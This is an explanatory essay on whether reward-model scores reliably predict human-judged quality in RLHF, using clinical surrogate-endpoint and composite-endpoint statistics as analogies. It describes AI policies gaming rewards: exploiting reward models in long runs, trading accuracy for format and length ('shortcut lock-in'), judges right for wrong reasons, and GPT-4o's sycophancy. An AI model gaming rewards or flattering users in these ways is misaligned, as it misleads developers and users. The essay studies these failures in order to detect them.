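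When the ratings for the last two runs arrive, run 5 shows a gain of 2 points, while the line predicted 9.7 (interval 2.6 to 16.7). Run 6 has three times the threshold gain in reward, and the line predicted a gain of 11.5 points (interval 2.5 to 20.5), but the policy loses 4 points and people prefer the baseline.

Over all six runs, the correlation is about −0.6. The R² of 0.36 does not show that the relation has changed direction, so a developer should always report the slope as well. The surrogate threshold effect no longer exists, because the interval includes zero at every gain.

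A curve that peaks at a gain of about 0.55 fits the six runs much better, with an R² of 0.92. This would make sense if runs 5 and 6 trained longest and had started to exploit the reward. But a curve with three adjustable parameters can fit six points well by chance, and the developer chose it after seeing the data. The fit is a good reason to train another policy to a gain of 0.9, but it can't reliably predict the outcome at a gain of 1.3.

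### Why the interval matters more than R²

R² depends on how much the runs differ as well as on how accurate the predictions are. Suppose each extra point of reward corresponds to 10 more points of win rate, and win rates scatter around the regression line with a standard deviation of 1 point. R² is then 0.5 if the gains in reward have a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.9 if they have a standard deviation of 0.3, even though the predictions are equally accurate. A developer could therefore raise R² just by adding a few very poor runs.

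Predictions can also be too imprecise to use even when R² is high. In the ovarian cancer study, where R² was 0.94, Buyse and colleagues predicted the effect on survival for eight of their units, and none of the predictions differed significantly from zero. For the largest unit, which had 274 patients, the predicted effect on the logarithm of survival time was 0.17 with a standard error of 0.13, so the drug combination could plausibly have lengthened survival or slightly shortened it.

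Regulators and assessment agencies use cut-offs for R², but a threshold effect is easier to act on because a doctor can judge whether a drug is likely to reach it. Sofeu and Rondeau (2020), in *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, reanalysed the ovarian cancer data and found a threshold hazard ratio of 0.76, so a new treatment would have to cut the rate of progression by about 24% before the model predicted any survival benefit. In follicular lymphoma, Simon and colleagues report a threshold of 11 percentage points. If half of the control group is in complete remission after 30 months, the remission rate with a new treatment has to reach 61% to predict a significant effect on progression-free survival.

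### Leave-one-out prediction

In leave-one-out prediction, the researcher removes one trial, fits the line to the others, predicts the effect on the outcome in the missing trial, and compares the prediction with what happened. They then repeat this for every trial. For the six training runs, the predicted changes in win rate are:

| Run | Actual change | Predicted from the rest of runs 1–4 | Predicted from the other five runs |
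|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | +3.7 | +10.3 |
| 2 | +6 | +4.7 | +4.8 |
| 3 | +5 | +6.3 | +4.2 |
| 4 | +8 | +7.3 | +1.7 |
| 5 | +2 | | +1.0 |
| 6 | −4 | | +4.7 |

A forecast that ignores the reward and always predicts the average of the other runs provides a baseline for these errors. Among the first four runs, the line has a typical error of 1.1 points and the baseline has one of 2.4, so the reward is useful. Among all six, the line's typical error is 5.3 points and the baseline's is 4.6, so the developer would predict better by ignoring the reward.

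The signal passes this test easily on the first four runs, but those results don't predict what happens in run 6. Leave-one-out prediction tests a signal on runs like those already in the set. To test it on different kinds of runs, the developer should leave out whole groups, such as every run from one base model or all the longest runs. Even that can't reveal a failure at a gain of 1.1 if no run has a gain above 0.7.

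Medical researchers usually count a prediction as successful if the observed effect falls inside its interval, so the result depends heavily on how wide the interval is. *Uncertainty in the Bayesian meta-analysis of normally distributed surrogate endpoints* (Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) compared several models on 25 comparisons from multiple sclerosis trials, with relapses as a surrogate for worsening disability. The models' central predictions were about equally accurate, but their intervals differed in width. The simplest model assumed that the line relating the two treatment effects held exactly in every trial and that the effect on relapses was measured without error. A model that dropped the first assumption had intervals almost twice as wide, and models that dropped both had intervals 2.4 to 3 times as wide.

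Every model failed to predict the result of one trial, except a model with greatly inflated intervals. The drug in that trial had reduced disability much more than relapses, and nothing about the patients seemed to explain the difference. Bujkiewicz and colleagues declined to call relapses a good surrogate on this evidence, though the other predictions had mostly been accurate.

A wide prediction interval is likely to contain the observed effect even when the prediction is too imprecise to be useful. Sofeu and Rondeau show leave-one-out results for 29 simulated trials of 20 patients each. The observed effect fell inside the interval in 23 trials, but in 14 of those the interval also included zero, so the prediction didn't show whether the treatment worked. A developer should count how many predictions were both correct and precise enough to support a decision.

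### When only a few runs are affordable

With one run, the developer can calculate only the effect on the outcome divided by the effect on the surrogate, which Buyse and colleagues call the relative effect. In run 4, win rate rose by 8 points and reward by 0.7, or about 11.4 points per unit of reward. Using this ratio to predict another run assumes that the line relating win-rate gains to reward gains passes through zero and that every run lies on it. A single run is also not enough to calculate a prediction interval.

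With four or five runs, the range of training lengths they cover matters most. If the developer had rated runs 1, 2, 4 and 6 instead of the first four, the correlation would have been about −0.6 and the problem would have been obvious. At least one run should therefore last as long as the developer ever expects to train, or somewhat longer.

Checkpoints don't count as separate trials, but having people rate several from run 6 would show roughly when its quality began to fall, without extra training.

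Smaller models make more runs affordable, and adding runs often narrows the margin of a prediction more than adding ratings per run. Suppose the developer can pay for 12,000 human comparisons and true effects typically lie 1 point from the line. Near the middle of the range, the margin of a prediction is about 6.5 points with four runs of 3,000 comparisons each, but about 4.3 points with 12 runs of 1,000 each. The developer then needs one or two full-sized runs to check that the line from the small models still holds at full size.

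Too little data can also make a good signal look bad. Sofeu and Rondeau simulated 30 trials of 20 patients in which the true trial-level R² was 0.8. Their model estimated it at 0.25, with a confidence interval from below zero to 0.80, and the surrogate threshold effect was too extreme for any real drug to reach. A poor result from a few runs is therefore weak evidence against a signal, unless the runs show something as clear as a higher reward with a lower win rate.

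For an important decision, it may be cheaper to skip the prediction and have people judge the new policy directly. In the example, the line based on four runs predicts that a gain of 0.5 will raise the win rate by 6.0 points, plus or minus 4.8. About 425 human comparisons between the new policy and the baseline would give an equally narrow interval and would still be valid if the policy had learned to exploit the reward. At Lambert's prices of one to ten dollars or more per comparison, they would cost a few hundred to several thousand dollars. The signal becomes worthwhile when the developer has dozens of policies to choose from and can have people check only the few it ranks highest.

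## What experiments with different reward models have found

The trial-level question is whether policies that gain more on a reward signal also gain more in human judgments. Answering it requires many policies scored with the same signal. A similar question is whether a reward model that does well on a benchmark will produce a good policy when used for training, but answering that requires many reward models, each used to train its own policy.

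A reward model that is too noisy to train on may still rank finished policies correctly, and one that trains a good policy in a short run may keep giving higher scores after the policy's quality has started to fall. Most published experiments with real training runs examine reward model benchmarks. They can help a developer choose a reward model, but they provide much less evidence about whether a higher reward after training reflects a real improvement.

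### Nine reward models on Chatbot Arena

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, trained nine policies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different public reward model, and then had people vote on the results.

They trained the policies with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs of responses and needs no loop of writing and scoring new ones. The base model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and the reward model scored them. The highest-scoring response became the "chosen" one, and a response at a randomly drawn rank became the "rejected" one. For each pair, DPO adjusts the policy to reduce:

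−log σ(β × [log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))])

Here π and π₀ are the probabilities that the policy and the starting model, respectively, give a response, and σ(x) is 1 / (1 + e^−x), the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model. The quantity shrinks when the chosen response becomes more probable, relative to the starting model, than the rejected one does. The weight β controls how far the policy moves. All nine policies were otherwise trained the same way, so apart from chance they differed only because the reward models preferred different responses.

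Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons between these policies and a few unmodified Llama models. The table compares the resulting scores with each reward model's pairwise accuracy and ranking correlation, both based on a separate set of 16,038 human votes. The ranking correlation measures how closely the reward model's ranking of 20 well-known language models matched people's ranking.

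| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Ranking correlation | Arena score of its policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| *Base model, no further training* | | | *1178* |
| Skywork-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
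| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

The best policy scored 38 points above the base model, which means it would win about 55% of votes between the two. Four policies scored slightly below the base model. Those differences are within the margin of error, but they mean that four well-regarded reward models brought no detectable gain. Frick and colleagues had picked the nine reward models from the high scorers on RewardBench, then the most widely used benchmark for reward models. Among these nine, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse policies.

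Pairwise accuracy predicted the Arena scores best, while the ranking correlation had almost no relation to them. Of the nine reward models, Skywork-27B ranked the 20 language models most like people did, but it had the lowest accuracy on single pairs, and its policy was no better than the base model. Its errors probably averaged out over thousands of responses when it ranked the models, but they can't average out when it has to pick the best of 16 responses to one prompt.

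Accuracy also has weaknesses. A rule that always prefers the longer response agreed with voters 59.8% of the time, more often than three of the nine reward models did. One of those three, OffsetBias, had been trained on data meant to remove biases such as a preference for length, and it produced the fourth-best policy.

Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's performance in its weakest category predicted its policy's score better than its average performance did. They split the votes into categories such as coding, mathematics and easy prompts, put the category scores on a common scale, and compared reward models by their low scores instead of their averages. When they used accuracy as the measure, the correlation peaked at 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak, which is the same concern that motivates combining signals by their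 worst value. This explanation fits DPO less well than a training loop in which the reward model scores the policy's new responses, because DPO never scores them.

### How much nine runs can show

Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77 between their measures and the Arena scores. To put an interval around a correlation r from n runs, statisticians usually convert it to a scale on which the error is roughly normal:

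z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with standard error 1 / √(n − 3)

For r = 0.77 and n = 9, z is 1.02 and the standard error is 0.41. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.22 to 1.82, which converts to correlations from 0.22 to 0.95, so the measure could be an excellent predictor or a poor one. The interval for r = 0.80 is 0.29 to 0.96, so the advantage of looking at weak categories could also be due to chance.

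This calculation assumes that the researchers chose one measure in advance, but they compared many. Their main results cover seven measures in seven categories of human votes and five measures on five benchmarks with checkable answers, for a total of 74 combinations. If all 74 were useless and independent, at least one would still reach 0.77 about 43% of the time. The real measures overlap a lot, so the risk is lower than 43%, but it isn't small.

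The result also depends heavily on two reward models. Across all nine models in the table, overall accuracy and Arena score correlate at 0.71. Without the two Athene models, the correlation drops to 0.28. The Athene models come from the same developers and probably share much of their training, so they are closer to one data point than to two.

The experiment needed more reward models, but more votes wouldn't have helped much. Each Arena score has a standard error of about 5 points, while the nine scores have a standard deviation of 17, so the votes measured the differences between policies fairly well.

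The experiment nevertheless was unusual because it used real people's votes on trained policies. Its 2024 result remains useful, but it covers only one small base model and one training method. Frick and colleagues warn that methods with a training loop may behave differently. Visitors also voted quickly, so a policy could have scored higher by pleasing them without being more correct.

### Benchmark scores that rise while policies stay the same

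In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder benchmark and tested whether it predicts the results of training. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing gets 25%.

They then trained 17 policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses the full loop of writing, scoring and adjusting. Each run started from the same model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, but used a different reward model. They evaluated each policy by its average score on nine automated benchmarks, without human ratings. The starting model averaged 54.1.

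The researchers also tested each reward model in best-of-16 selection, where a model writes 16 answers to a prompt and the reward model picks one. This does not change the model that writes the answers. The two outcome columns below use different sets of tasks, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Reward models | Score on RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO | Best-of-16 selection |
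|---|---|---|---|
| Nine matched to the policy | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 |
| Three built on a different model | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 | 54.7 to 56.4 |
| Two trained on different prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 | 49.2 to 50.0 |
| Three made bad on purpose | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 |

The nine matched reward models have benchmark scores ranging from 50 to 69, but the policies trained with them differ by only 1.2 points. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score trained a slightly better policy than the one with the highest. On this evidence, raising a reward model's score within this range would not have improved the policy trained with PPO.

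That may be too pessimistic. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each policy across several training settings. If one reward model led to a collapse late in training and another didn't, picking the best checkpoint would hide the difference. The nine benchmarks may also miss qualities that people would notice.

The three reward models built on a different model from the policy's had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at picking answers, but the policies trained with them barely improved on the starting model. The two underlying models weren't even very different, since these reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares its base model with Tulu 3. For PPO, Malik and colleagues therefore advise against simply downloading the highest-scoring reward model, and suggest applying its training recipe to a model from the same line as the policy.

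Across all 17 runs, the benchmark score and the policy's score correlate at +0.72. Without the three reward models trained on reversed preferences, the correlation among the other 14 is −0.72. The positive correlation mostly shows that reward models trained on reversed preferences produce bad policies. The other 14 runs are more relevant to most developers, who are choosing among decent reward models. However, the negative correlation isn't a general rule, because it comes mainly from three of the 14 that were built on a different model from the rest.

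For best-of-16 selection, the benchmark was much more useful. Across 113 reward models, its score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers. The 95% interval is 0.82 to 0.91, which is somewhat too narrow because many of the models were variants trained by the same team. The difference from PPO makes sense because a reward model used for selection scores only answers from an unchanged model, while in PPO its scores have to remain a good guide as the policy changes.

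Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, ran a similar test for reward models that should reflect an individual user's preferences. They trained a very small policy with PPO on each of six reward models, and an LLM judge graded the results against each user's criteria. The benchmark's ranking of the six reward models correlated with the ranking of their policies at 0.37, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two older benchmarks. A random ordering of six reward models would do at least as well about a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence for the paper's claim that its benchmark is a faithful predictor. The paper defends the rankings with narrow confidence intervals based on roughly 1,000 test examples per subject area. Those intervals show that each reward model's accuracy is well measured, but the correlation still rests on only six reward models.

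### Checking a judge's reasons as well as its verdicts

Some newer reward models write out their reasoning before they choose between two responses. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. On three benchmarks, their accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. The study then used each as the reward model for training Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B got much worse on tests of science, coding and general ability, while the other kept improving.

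The researchers suspected that RRM-32B often gave the right verdict for the wrong reason. In their example, a user has frozen during a presentation, and a judge compares a comforting response with a clinical one. The judge correctly prefers the comforting response, but only because it has bullet points. An accuracy test would count this as a success, but a policy trained on the judge would learn to write bullet points.

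To measure this, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each correct verdict, drawing on human reviewers' comments where the dataset had them. Gemini then checked whether the judge's reasoning identified the same deciding factor. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that didn't match the reference, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. On 53 examples that people also checked, Gemini's decisions agreed well with theirs (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect).

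The fidelity score is the share of examples with both a correct verdict and a matching reason. On HelpSteer3, it had a correlation of 0.947 with how well the trained policies did, compared with 0.366 for ordinary accuracy. The other two benchmarks gave similar results.

The paper doesn't state how many policies these figures are based on, but its tables are consistent with seven. With seven, the 95% intervals are −0.53 to 0.88 for accuracy and 0.68 to 0.99 for fidelity. Most of the gap between the two correlations comes from the one policy that collapsed. Among the other six, the correlations are 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity, a very small difference.

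The collapsed run is still worth including, because developers most want a warning of this kind of failure, and the fidelity score gave one where accuracy didn't. But it is only one failure, and the researchers developed the measure after examining the two judges involved. The score would be much more convincing if it predicted the next collapse.

The experiment evaluated the policies by their average score on eight automated benchmarks, again without human ratings. In the best run this average rose from 53.9 to 61.7. All of the gain came from three tests of conversation and general requests, which LLM judges grade, and scores on the other five fell slightly. The experiment may therefore partly show that training on one LLM judge raises scores from other LLM judges.

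When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to give correct verdicts, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with mismatched reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. Training that also rewarded matching reasons raised accuracy to 76.3% and cut the mismatches to 29.2%. Because accuracy rose in both runs, tracking it alone would not have revealed that mismatches increased in the first.

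### When a reward model barely separates a policy's responses

Accuracy measures whether a reward model puts two responses in the right order, not how far apart it scores them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the distance matters too.

In the earlier example of a training step, scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 gave the best response a push of +1.33. If the scores were 1.02, 1.01, 1.01 and 1.00, the order would be the same but the push would be only +0.013. Multiplying every score by 100 would restore the push to +1.33 in this case. It works less well when the reward model's scores vary widely across responses in general but barely across the ones this policy writes, because it would also magnify the occasional extreme score. Some algorithms rescale the scores within each group of responses, which evens out the size of the pushes but amplifies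 noise when the real differences are small.

Razin and colleagues measure the separation by reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a policy's own responses to the same prompt. If V is this variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts, they prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to:

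V^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. The same limit applies to the true quality of the responses, however accurate the reward model is.

They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can improve a policy far more slowly than one that gets almost every pair wrong. The accurate model might rank every possible response correctly but give nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write. The inaccurate one might rank most responses wrongly but score one excellent response far above the rest. The policy then soon learns to write that response, and the true quality of its output rises quickly. The proof shows that accuracy alone can't guarantee useful training, though it treats the policy as a simple table of probabilities, and no real reward model is this extreme.

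In the main experiment, the researchers trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters using six reward models. One had perfect accuracy by construction, because the researchers took the "true" reward and squeezed its scores together without changing their order. The other five were ordinary reward models, with accuracies of about 59% to 66% on the policy's own responses. Training on the squeezed reward raised true quality much more slowly than training on the less accurate models. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on an ordinary reward model worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the gains from ordinary reward models levelled off sooner and could turn into losses as the policy began to exploit their errors.

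After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true quality, while accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated at −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy did best, at 0.94. The proofs are better evidence than these correlations, which, as in the other studies, come from very few points. There were only six reward models, and the researchers built one of them to be accurate but ineffective. They note that accuracy isn't always negatively related to the gain. The "true" reward also came from another reward model, ArmoRM, standing in for people.

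A reward model with high variance can also fail if it is inaccurate. In another experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B gave every policy's responses the most widely spread scores, and the reward it assigned rose the most during training. But because it was inaccurate, true quality didn't rise to match. A developer who chose the reward model whose own reward rose the most would have chosen the wrong one.

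Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. If a reward model gives much higher scores to a kind of response that one policy sometimes produces and another never does, only the first policy can learn from those scores. Razin and colleagues found that the best of the four reward models depended on the starting policy. This might partly explain why mismatched reward models did so badly in the PPO runs of Malik and colleagues, although their experiment didn't test it.

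Checking the variance takes little work because it needs no human ratings. Before training, a developer can have the policy write ten responses to each of a few hundred prompts, score them, and compare the spread of scores within each prompt with the spread across all responses. If nearly all responses to the same prompt get the same score, a long training run is likely to achieve little.

A combined reward needs its own check. Razin and colleagues suggest that using several reward models makes it less likely that the policy's responses will all score about the same. That is plausible when one signal separates responses that another can't. But signals can also cancel out. Suppose a developer averages two signals, each with a variance of 1 across responses to the same prompt:

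variance of the average = ¼ + ¼ + ½ × correlation between the signals

If the signals are uncorrelated, the variance of the combined reward is 0.5. If they correlate at −0.8, as signals for detail and brevity might, it is only 0.1, so the combined reward separates the responses poorly even though each signal separates them well on its own.

### What a two-level test of a combined reward would need

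None of these five studies validates a combined reward at both the individual level and the trial level. Frick and colleagues came closest by testing an ensemble of LLM judges, which agreed with voters on 68.6% of pairs, more than any single judge or reward model in the comparison. They didn't train a policy on the ensemble, so the result is evidence only at the individual level.

Their experiment could be extended to answer the still-open trial-level question directly, because it already has nine policies trained from one base model, with human votes on each. Someone could score fresh responses from all nine and from the base model with the same combined reward, then check whether the policies with larger gains in reward also have larger leads on the Arena. This would need no new votes or training runs.

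Nine policies would still give a wide prediction interval, and all of them went through the same mild form of training. A combined reward could pass that test and still fail in a long PPO run like the one that collapsed with RRM-32B. The set would also need such runs, with people rating the policies before and after quality starts to fall.

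## When a combined score rises and the part that matters falls

A combined reward can fail even if every signal in it measures something users want. The minor parts can improve enough to raise the total while the most important part gets worse. Clinical trials have the same problem with composite endpoints, which count several different events as one outcome. Medical researchers have measured how often the minor events account for the result.

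### Why trials combine outcomes

In most trials with a composite endpoint, a patient reaches it as soon as any event on a list happens. Heart trials often use "major adverse cardiac events", which usually means a non-fatal stroke, non-fatal heart attack or death from cardiovascular causes. Progression-free survival is also a composite.

The main attraction of a composite endpoint is that more patients have an event. Suppose 3% of untreated patients die during a trial and another 9% have a non-fatal heart attack or stroke. For an 80% chance of detecting a drug that cuts deaths by a fifth, researchers need about 11,400 patients in each group. If the drug also cuts non-fatal heart attacks and strokes by a fifth, a trial that counts all three kinds of event needs only about 2,600 in each group.

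Patients and doctors then have to know whether the result applies to the events they fear most. Baracaldo-Santamaría, Feliciano-Alfonso and colleagues (2023), in *Making Sense of Composite Endpoints in Clinical Research*, recommend three checks:

- Are the components of similar importance to patients?
- Do the more and less important ones happen about equally often?
- Does the treatment reduce each of them by a similar proportion?

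If a drug cut every component of a composite outcome by a fifth, the composite result would hold for each component, however much they differed in importance and frequency. In the HOPE trial of ramipril, cardiovascular deaths fell by 26%, heart attacks by 20% and strokes by 32%, so the 22% fall in the composite is a fair summary of all three. Often, though, the effects differ more, and the composite then mostly reflects the effect on the most common event, whatever its importance.

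### Diabetes or death in the DREAM trial

The DREAM trial tested whether rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, could prevent type 2 diabetes in people with raised blood sugar. Its composite endpoint was diabetes or death. *Effect of rosiglitazone on the frequency of diabetes* (Gerstein, Yusuf and colleagues, 2006) reports the results after a median follow-up of three years. A hazard ratio of 0.40 means events happened at 40% of the rate on placebo.

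| | Rosiglitazone (2,635 people) | Placebo (2,634 people) | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes or death | 306 (11.6%) | 686 (26.0%) | 0.40 (0.35 to 0.46) |
| Diabetes | 280 (10.6%) | 658 (25.0%) | 0.38 (0.33 to 0.44) |
| Death | 30 (1.1%) | 33 (1.3%) | 0.91 (0.55 to 1.49) |
| Heart failure (not in the composite) | 14 (0.5%) | 2 (0.1%) | |

The drug cut "diabetes or death" by 60% but had no detectable effect on death. In *Waking up from the DREAM of preventing diabetes with drugs*, Montori, Isley and Guyatt (2007) call it a mistake to describe the result as a reduction in "diabetes or death" and would instead report a 62% reduction in diabetes.

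The composite would hardly have shown a harmful effect on death either. If 66 people had died on rosiglitazone, twice as many as on placebo, at most 342 people in the rosiglitazone group (13.0%) would have reached the endpoint, still half the rate on placebo.

Gerstein and colleagues included death because people who died might have developed diabetes at a different rate from those who survived. In the extreme case, a drug could appear to prevent diabetes by killing people before they developed it. Montori and colleagues consider this implausible for rosiglitazone. The concern is more realistic for language models, because a policy that refuses to answer makes no factual errors. A developer who counts errors should therefore count refusals too.

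A secondary composite of cardiovascular events, which included heart failure, was about the same in both groups, even though heart failure was seven times as common on rosiglitazone. The trial's investigators estimated that treating 1,000 people for three years would result in about 144 fewer diagnoses of diabetes and four or five more cases of heart failure. Montori and colleagues, who cite these figures, point out that the diagnosis is itself a surrogate. Doctors diagnose diabetes when blood sugar crosses a threshold, and rosiglitazone lowers blood sugar, so the drug may have been treating the disease early instead of preventing it.

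### How often minor events drive the result

DREAM was not unusual. Ferreira-González, Busse and colleagues (2007), in *Problems with use of composite end points in cardiovascular trials*, reviewed 114 trials published in six leading journals in 2002 and early 2003. Eleven doctors sorted the components into five classes: death, critical, major, moderate and minor. For 46 composites that mixed serious and less serious events, the reviewers could estimate what each class added:

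| Events counted | Median share of control group with an event | Median reduction with treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Death and critical events | 2.5% | 13% |
| With major events added | 8.7% | 17% |
| With moderate and minor events added | 21.7% | 24% |

Of these 46 composites, 27 showed a statistically significant effect. Only seven of the 27 still did when the reviewers left out moderate and minor events and counted just death, critical and major events.

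Part of that drop is unavoidable, because removing more than half of the events makes any result less likely to be significant. But treatments also had a smaller effect on deaths, which they reduced by 8% across all the trials with data, compared with 33% for minor events. A later review of 63 heart trials, *Sample size requirement in trials that use the composite endpoint*, found the same pattern. The least important component, procedures to reopen blocked arteries, had both the highest event rate and the largest treatment effect.

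*Prevalence of bias attributable to composite outcome in clinical trials* reports a different pattern. It covers 91 trials from 2019 and 2020, in 13 areas of medicine, and compares each treatment's effect on the composite outcome with its effect on deaths. The two effects differed detectably in 23 trials. The composite understated the effect on deaths in 17 of these and showed an effect in the opposite direction in the other six. The reviewers found no trial in which the composite significantly overstated the effect on deaths.

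A composite can therefore hide a benefit as well as a harm. But the method is poor at detecting exaggeration, because it divides the log hazard ratio for the composite by the log hazard ratio for deaths. When the effect on deaths is close to zero, the result is almost meaningless, as with Freedman and colleagues' "proportion explained". For DREAM the ratio would be about 10, with a margin of error of about 50, so the method wouldn't find a significant overstatement even in this trial.

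In *Bias in the Composite Outcomes of Kidney-Cardio Protective Trials*, Bellos, Marinaki and Benetou (2026) applied the same ratio to 38 composites from eight kidney trials. The number of components made no detectable difference to how well a composite agreed with the most serious event. Agreement was best when that event made up half to three quarters of the events counted. By analogy, the safety of a combined reward depends more on how much of the change in the total comes from the signal that matters than on how many signals it combines.

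### The same fault in a weighted sum of rewards

In a combined reward, the easiest signal to improve has the same role as the most common event. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on mathematics problems. They added three equally weighted rewards, each from 0 to 1, for a correct answer, the required format and a controlled length.

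Between training steps 35 and 40, the sum of the rewards rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The sum rose because the format and length rewards together went from 1.187 to 1.883 out of a possible 2. The responses also became much shorter.

The researchers then tested the trained policy on three sets of competition problems. The table gives the averages out of 100, together with those of a policy trained with their remedy, which adjusts the weights during training:

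| | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| Adjusted weights | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

With fixed weights, the mean score rose by 29 points and accuracy fell by 18. The relative loss was largest on the hardest set, where accuracy fell from 26% to 7%. A developer who chose the policy with the highest mean score would have picked the least accurate of the three.

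None of the signals has to be wrong for this to happen. Yuan and colleagues used GRPO, a training algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt. The policy writes eight responses, and the push on each one is:

(its reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The two groups below are invented. "Neat" means that a response has the right format and length, and "messy" means that it has neither.

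| Group | Responses | Reward | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 3 correct but messy | 1 | +0.50 |
| | 1 wrong but neat | 2 | +1.85 |
| | 4 wrong and messy | 0 | −0.84 |
| Later in training | 2 correct but messy | 1 | −1.62 |
| | 6 wrong but neat | 2 | +0.54 |

Early on, training reinforces the neat wrong answer almost four times as strongly as the correct ones. Later, neat wrong answers are common enough to raise the group's average score, and training makes the correct answers less likely. Once all eight responses are neat and wrong, training doesn't make any of them more or less likely.

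A correct and neat answer would still score 3 and be strongly reinforced, so the policy could recover in principle. But hard problems often need long reasoning, and a policy that has learned to write short responses will rarely solve them. Yuan and colleagues call this "shortcut lock-in".

The researchers also tried giving accuracy more weight, with 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for each of the other components. A correct but messy answer then earned 1.5, the same as a wrong but neat one. Accuracy after training was 45.92%, better than with equal weights but still 10 percentage points below the untrained model.

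Fixed weights do not always fail like this. With the same three rewards and equal weights, the accuracy of another model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, rose from 8.49% to 15.87%. It started with few correct answers, so its accuracy had less room to fall. The problem was also mild when the rewards tended to rise together. In a test with scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, all from one reward model, equal weights gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct an average of 78.92, and adjusting the weights raised it only to 79.50.

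### Adjusting the weights during training

The remedy is called Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection. It recalculates the weights as training goes on, giving more weight to a reward that is lagging behind the others, varies a lot relative to its average, or has stopped improving. The factor for lagging is:

ln(1 + e^(5 × (average of all the rewards − average of this reward)))

The method multiplies the lagging factor by factors for variability and progress, then rescales the weights to average 1. At step 40 of the failed run, accuracy was 0.09 and the other two rewards averaged 0.94. The lagging factor alone would give accuracy a weight of 2.6 and the others 0.2 each. A correct but messy answer would then score 2.6 and a wrong but neat one 0.4.

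In the mathematics experiment, adjusting the weights raised accuracy about 5 points above the untrained model. The advantage over fixed weights was smaller with other training algorithms. With PPO, for example, accuracy was 54.34% with fixed weights and 57.79% with adjusted ones.

The method gives more weight to whichever reward lags, because it has no information about which one matters most. In mathematics the hardest reward to earn was also the most important, but that won't always be true. If the policy answered nearly everything correctly and only length lagged, weight would shift to length. A broken signal that no response could satisfy would get more and more of the weight. A developer can set a permanent preference for one reward, but Yuan and colleagues warn that their method does not check whether the rewards themselves are valid.

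Changing the weights also makes validation harder, because the developer has to rescore all the policies with one fixed formula before comparing their gains. The evidence is limited to models with up to 8 billion parameters and two or three rewards at a time, and it includes no new human ratings.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar failure seems to have reached the public in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o extremely sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains on reward signals from several sources, and that the choice of signals and their weights shape the model's behaviour.

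The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model handled memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Adding a useful signal can make the combined score rise while the primary score falls, as an invented example shows. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the weights add up to 1, the frank answer has the higher total when the thumbs signal has less than a third of the weight. Above a third, the flattering answer has the higher total, and training makes flattery more common.

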